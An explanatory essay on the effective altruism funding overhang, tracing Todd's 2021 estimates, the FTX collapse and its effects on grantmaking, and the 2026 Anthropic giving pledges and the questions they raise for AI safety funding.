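Money still has value during a funding overhang because its owners can keep it. Another $1 million might achieve little if spent this year, but could matter a great deal once there are more people to employ. The overhang could end with billions still unspent, once donors were choosing between good projects now and good projects later. It could also exist in one field and not in another. Well-run AI alignment groups, for example, might have more money than they could use for hiring while some other useful field could absorb plenty.

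This is compatible with Todd's account of the value of a dollar over decades. Cotton-Barratt was describing how many more people a dollar would employ that year, which can be close to zero while the dollar's long-term value remains substantial.

Cotton-Barratt accepted that extra money could have some effect by raising salaries. Readers of 80,000 Hours' original 2021 article had already asked why organisations did not pay more if people were so scarce. Todd guessed that doubling salaries would enlarge the pool of candidates by only about 10%. In his example, ten staff each cost $100,000 and produce $1 million of value, for a net gain of $9 million. Doubling everyone's pay to attract an eleventh person would raise the total cost to $2.2 million and reduce the net gain to $8.8 million. If a 20% rise were enough to attract that person, the net gain would increase to about $9.7 million. A rise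 of roughly 80% would break even. One critic thought members cared more about pay than Todd supposed, since few of those in well-paid jobs gave away more than half their income. The shortage of people therefore depended partly on what organisations were willing to pay.

Another objection was that a surplus of money exists only relative to a hiring standard. A commenter pointed out that more applicants below the standard would not reduce the surplus. Cotton-Barratt agreed, adding that meeting the standard depends on people's knowledge of the field as well as their ability, and on finding them the right role. He did not think this changed the concept, but it does affect how a surplus can be measured. Money was scarce relative to everyone who applied to the Future Fund's open call. There was an overhang only relative to those who met the funder's standard, and a funder could eliminate it by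 lowering the standard far enough.

### Did small donors still matter?

With billions of dollars waiting for good projects, people giving a few thousand could reasonably wonder whether their gifts mattered. In November 2021 one forum member had argued that they probably shouldn't give in the usual way. The member reasoned that if Open Philanthropy had declined to fund a project, a small donor should doubt that it was a good idea. If Open Philanthropy already funded it, a small gift would only save the foundation money, which it had little need of because it gave away 1% of its capital a year. The member advised small donors to support individuals they knew, or projects too odd or too small for a large foundation.

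Todd answered with a model that used invented numbers to show what happens when new money arrives. The first $1 billion spent on a problem produces 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion produces 100, and the $100 billion after that produces 10. Donors with $10 billion average 190 units per dollar, but their last dollar produces 100. If small donors add $1 million, their money also produces 100 units per dollar, so it does less good per dollar than the average but is still well worth giving. If another donor instead adds $10 billion, that money averages only 19 units per dollar.

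The sharp steps exaggerate the fall. Todd thought the real returns were probably close to logarithmic, in which case the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total:

value of the next dollar ∝ 1 ÷ total funds

If doubling the money halves the value of the next dollar, the increase in Todd's totals from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021 would lower a bar of 10 units to about 2.2. That is close to the 2 he later guessed for longtermist work. The match may be a coincidence, because those totals cover every cause and the rule assumes that nobody discovers new opportunities.

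The model works only if large donors eventually spend what small donors save them. Todd expected them to, as they hired more grantmakers and gradually lowered their bar for funding. Cotton-Barratt relied on the same assumption when he wrote that, at worst, a small gift returns someone else's dollar to the common reserve. He added that small donors sometimes know of good projects that a large funder would need time to investigate, or would never find.

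### Who had spread the idea

In a comment on Todd's July post, Vaidehi Agarwalla, another forum member, complained that he had not properly acknowledged his own part in popularizing the term. She thought 80,000 Hours had a pattern of promoting a simple, engaging idea to a mass audience when its specific advice suited only a few readers, then publishing a correction that said the community had gone too far. These corrections, she said, often didn't mention that 80,000 Hours' own earlier writing had contributed to the problem. Her other examples included earning to give and "talent gaps".

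Todd replied that he had not meant to hide his role, and added a link to the 2021 article. He agreed there was "something in the direction of this general pattern", but said he had been explicit about his part in the other cases. He added that 80,000 Hours had never retracted the large majority of its key positions. He said he found it hard to predict how people would misread him, and asked whether she would prefer him to post half as often and check more beforehand.

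A reader of 80,000 Hours' 2021 article warned Todd early on that people might remember the headline about abundant money, forget the caveat about volatile cryptocurrency wealth, and be discouraged from earning to give. Todd agreed that messaging was a risk, but was also "pretty worried" about the opposite problem, that people would not be ambitious enough.

Todd told Agarwalla that the overhang was a less serious case than earning to give because he did not think it had led anyone to take the wrong career. He offered no data on this. The 2021 article had urged people who were earning to give to consider switching, partly because of the surplus, so some readers may well have changed jobs because of it.

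## From the FTX collapse to the Anthropic fortunes

FTX failed in November 2022. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the Future Fund's team resigned together on 11 November. They questioned whether the businesses behind the fund were legitimate and expected that the fund could not honour many of its grants. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

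ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had received the first part of a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation. The foundation put the 2023 and 2024 payments on hold. The Future Fund had offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a statistics site, but the site's trustees rejected the money after checking the donor.

Groups that had already received FTX money could also lose it, because the bankruptcy process allowed "clawbacks", demands to return payments made before the failure. An organisation could owe the money even if it had already spent the grant on salaries. Tan (2024) therefore left FTX out of a count of grants in *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* and treated its money as closer to loans.

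### How much wealth disappeared

Forum members soon recalculated Todd's estimate of committed funds. They first guessed that the total had fallen by about 70%, but that figure relied on a Forbes estimate of $5.8 billion for Moskovitz's wealth. Moskovitz said that Bloomberg's estimate of $11.3 billion was about right and that his foundations held another $3 billion. This reduced the estimated loss to about 55%.

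The table reconstructs the revised estimate. It keeps Todd's 10% discount on Moskovitz's wealth, halves the entry for other cryptocurrency donors in line with the forum members' guess, and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Donors | July 2021, $ billion | November 2022, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 12.9 |
| FTX team | 16.5 | 2.0 |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | 1.0 |
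| All others | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Total | 46.1 | 21.0 |

On these figures, FTX accounts for 58% of the loss and Moskovitz for 38%. The movement would have lost more than $10 billion of expected donations even if FTX had survived. The $2 billion left in the FTX row was a guess made within days of the bankruptcy, and removing it increases the total decline to 59%.

Todd's illustration of the surplus can be run again with the lower total. The results are a recalculation and not Todd's own figures. A 55% loss turns his rounded $50 billion into $22.5 billion, while the 2,250 employees still cost $225 million a year:

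(2% × $22.5bn) − (2,250 × $100,000) = $225m

The surplus falls 71%, from $775 million to $225 million, because the capital shrinks while the wage bill stays the same. If each person costs $300,000, the wage bill is $675 million, and a surplus of $325 million before the crash becomes a shortfall of $225 million after it. The formula therefore cannot establish whether the movement as a whole was short of money in 2023, but it shows how little room there was for expensive staff.

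### Scarcity returns

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it paused most new longtermist commitments for about a month while it decided how far to raise its bar for funding. It was raising the bar because projects that had lost FTX's support would now compete for its grants, its own assets had fallen, and the field was still growing. It admitted that it had no precise formula for the bar, and its grantmakers worked from general guidance about which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject.

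Open Philanthropy still expected to spend billions on longtermist work over the coming decades. One forum member argued that it should spend more in the following year, because the people and ideas were still there and each remaining dollar was likely to do an unusual amount of good. Others replied that a grant from FTX did not prove a project was worth saving. They preferred short exit grants that would give staff about three months to find other work.

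The Long-Term Future Fund had much less to fall back on. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated in *April 2023* that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022. By July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending. It put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that had cleared the higher bar, because it wanted to support them but could not safely pay for them.

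In February 2022 the fund gave three engineers $200,000 to spend four months building Manifold Markets, a prediction site that uses play money. In June 2023 Linchuan Zhang, who assessed the grant, thought the team was doing at least as well as expected. But Zhang was less sure of the grant's overall value, partly because $200,000 was "arguably much more costly now than a year ago".

Funding for meta work also rose and fell, even without FTX. Tan counted $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy drove most of the change. Its grants for building up the fields that work on global catastrophic risks tripled in 2022, then fell to twice their 2021 level. Total meta funding in 2023 was still 7% higher than in 2021, so the shortage arose partly because organisations had expected funding to stay at its 2022 level. Those that had hired staff on that basis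 faced a 39% fall in total funding.

### Too few grantmakers, and too few funders

Open Philanthropy again struggled to find ways to spend money on technical AI safety. Peter Favaloro, one of its grantmakers, wrote that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held back its work for a year or two. He also said that the team had looked for opportunities it was missing and was surprised to find so few excellent projects ready for funding. Todd had described both shortages in 2021.

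More grantmakers did lead to more grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) roughly tripled the headcount of its technical AI safety team over a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team's staff, who were again judging their own grants, thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If they were right, the team had been leaving good projects unfunded when it spent less.

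Austin Chen, one of the three Manifold engineers, now runs Manifund, a platform for funding such projects. In his talk *About me and Manifund*, he put total spending on AI safety in 2025 at $100–500 million, about a thousandth of spending on frontier AI. Todd estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many groups relied on it for around 80% of their budgets.

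Good Ventures had also stopped supporting some kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and groups linked to the rationalist community, an online movement that overlaps with EA. As a private foundation, it could not fund political campaigns and could do little to support lobbying. A group in one of these areas could be badly short of money while Coefficient Giving struggled to spend its own. Coefficient Giving estimated that the projects it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. That gap makes it hard to describe the field as having either a surplus or a shortage of money.

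### What critics said after the collapse

Critics now argued that the movement had planned its spending around paper wealth. Its two largest fortunes depended on technology shares and cryptocurrency, which fell together in 2022. A forum member wrote in late 2025 that nobody could have been expected to foresee the fraud, but that young, fast-growing companies often fail and the movement had relied too heavily on FTX's money.

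Todd and MacAskill had both warned that FTX could crash, so they did not hide the volatility. The warnings are a weaker defense of Todd's five-year forecast and career advice, because he based both on a total that included FTX at its full estimated value.

Another complaint was that the apparent surplus had led people to leave earning to give for direct work. One forum member recalled in 2026 that many people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations, and that the money had disappeared months later. More people were then competing for roughly the old amount of funding. The member guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career changes they would regret, but had no data. 80,000 Hours revised its advice in May 2023, after people had already resigned.

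Organisations had also known that their income was fragile. Kahn found that the Centre for Effective Altruism had listed the loss of major donors as a significant risk in its filings with the British charity regulator. A former employee pointed to Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, as an earlier warning about cryptocurrency donors. Delo had pledged much of his wealth and given to EA groups before US prosecutors indicted him in 2020. He later pleaded guilty to failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering.

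The quality of the Future Fund's grants received less attention than the source of its money. In November 2026 Nathan Young, who had asked the forum for megaprojects five years earlier, thought freewheeling regranting might be returning. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) invited people to name the most harmful grants. Young and Chen replied first, and neither named one. Chen thought the fund's main errors were things it had failed to do. He also doubted that keeping regrantors' names private had worked. Manifund publishes the names of its regrantors.

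Young had heard that some groups of friends had performed for regrantors, and that one regrantor had favoured people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and do not show how common such conduct was. More generally, he argued that large EA organisations should have paid for investigations of their biggest donors, Moskovitz and Tuna as well as Bankman-Fried.

### The Anthropic fortunes

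By then, another fortune had revived the argument. Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's value was rising quickly. In March 2026 the pledges were worth about $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.) In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used a later private share price and estimated their value at more than twice as much.

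Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and the pledges at $112 billion. The pledges were then worth almost two and a half times everything Todd counted in 2021. But in its filing, Anthropic described them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when to give, how much or to whom.

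Other large sums may follow. Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a company-owned Public Benefit Fund, and about half its staff take part in a scheme that matches their gifts of shares. Together, the fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares were worth about $144 billion on 23 November. These totals are not comparable with Todd's $46 billion, because he counted only money he expected to go to EA causes. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable for giving, and Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from EA.

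If the founders gave away 2% of the pledged amount each year, the rate in Todd's illustration, that would be $2.2 billion a year. A quarter of that would exceed the top of Chen's range for the entire AI safety field in 2025.

### Who could give it away?

Hazell (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked in AI safety grantmaking. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. Others concluded that a few dozen people could not manage the new money.

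Coefficient Giving had three grant investigators on its technical team in late 2025, or about $47 million in grants for each. At that rate, 30 to 60 people could direct between $1.4 billion and $2.8 billion a year. But the team said that even then it often lacked grantmaker time, and a former colleague recalled good proposals that waited too long or were rejected because nobody could assess them properly. Large renewals for known groups also take less work per dollar than small grants to new ones. The existing grantmakers could probably move far more money, but they would find fewer new projects to fund with it.

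One proposal was to pay for results through large prizes, so that spending would depend less on the number of grantmakers. Its author cited the $10 million Ansari prize for private spaceflight, which drew more than $100 million of spending from 26 teams. But a prize needs a target that judges can recognise, and much of AI safety has no agreed target comparable to reaching space.

### How the new money differs from FTX's

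Anthropic's shares now trade on a public market, unlike FTX's, which never did, but the founders and staff cannot yet use most of theirs. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. The founders face restrictions for up to a year, although they may be able to sell some shares after about six months. Staff can put shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax benefit but set no deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

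The new donors outnumber the handful of people who ran FTX and can disagree about what to support, but their wealth still depends on one share price. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so two of the field's older sources of money may now gain and lose value with the company. Chen (2026) suspected in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both were heavily exposed to AI. In 2021, by contrast, the two main fortunes came from different industries.

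Chen's first question was how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft had asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, and got an answer of 10%, which the commenter thought was, if anything, too low. A fall of that size from the listing price would reduce the founders' pledges to $22.4 billion, almost exactly what Todd had counted for Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy in 2021. Another commenter suggested that this might matter less than it seems, because slower AI progress would make safety funding less urgent. Organisations would still need money to pay their staff, however.

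If Anthropic's share price crashed, grantees could lose future income but would be unlikely to have to repay what they had spent, so the worst part of 2022 would probably not be repeated. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, told Transformer that Anthropic sells a product that brings in real revenue, and that a fall in its share price would not by itself give anyone a claim on donations already made.

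The new money brings a conflict of interest that mattered much less with FTX. Many AI safety groups study or criticise Anthropic, and some may review its safety claims. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might do such reviews. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, a research group, accepts money from AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees.

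Groups that want to halt AI development may receive little of the money, even if no donor tries to influence a grantee. Stan (2026) added in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A crash could shrink the budgets of the people investigating the industry just when its companies are under pressure to cut costs.

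### The case for giving early

In December 2025 Kaufman considered giving more than his usual half of his income, because he expected Anthropic's staff to become large donors. Suppose a charity will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to give. If the donor splits the money evenly, the charity receives $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving it all this year instead raises this year's income by 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%. Under the logarithmic rule Todd used, a dollar given this year would do about nine times as much good as a dollar given next year.

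The gain also depends on whether organisations need time to grow. Kaufman thought they did, and that early money could prepare them to use later money well. One reply was that large funders expecting a surge in donations should already have moved some spending earlier, which would narrow the gap between the two years. Coefficient Giving did some of this in July 2026, when it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work.

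Kaufman's advice puts the risk on donors, whereas the expansion of 2022 put it on charities. When a donor gives savings early, the charity has the money and can budget for it. If the Anthropic donations never arrive, the donor has only given sooner than necessary. A charity that hires staff because it expects those donations takes the risk itself. In spring 2026, an Anthropic employee warned forum members against making hard-to-reverse career decisions based on a possible stock market listing.

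### Todd's forecast after five years

Todd predicted in July 2021 that the overhang would last at least until July 2026, but a shortage began in longtermist work as a whole only 16 months later. The Long-Term Future Fund's frozen grants in 2023 are hard to reconcile with a surplus across the field.

The forecast was more accurate for Open Philanthropy, which still had billions of dollars and too few grantmakers to spend them quickly on technical AI safety. But Todd had made a much broader claim, that the movement had more money than people, and after 2022 a capable person's chances of funding depended heavily on whether one funder liked the work.

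Todd also thought that another donor would probably soon start giving $100 million a year, with about $20 billion to give in all. By March 2026 the Anthropic pledges were worth more than $20 billion on paper, but they were promises, not yearly grants. The Navigation Fund, built on Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency wealth, was giving a little over $60 million a year by 2025. Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, so some new money was available within the five years of Todd's forecast. Most of the staff's shares will become available about nine months after that period ended.
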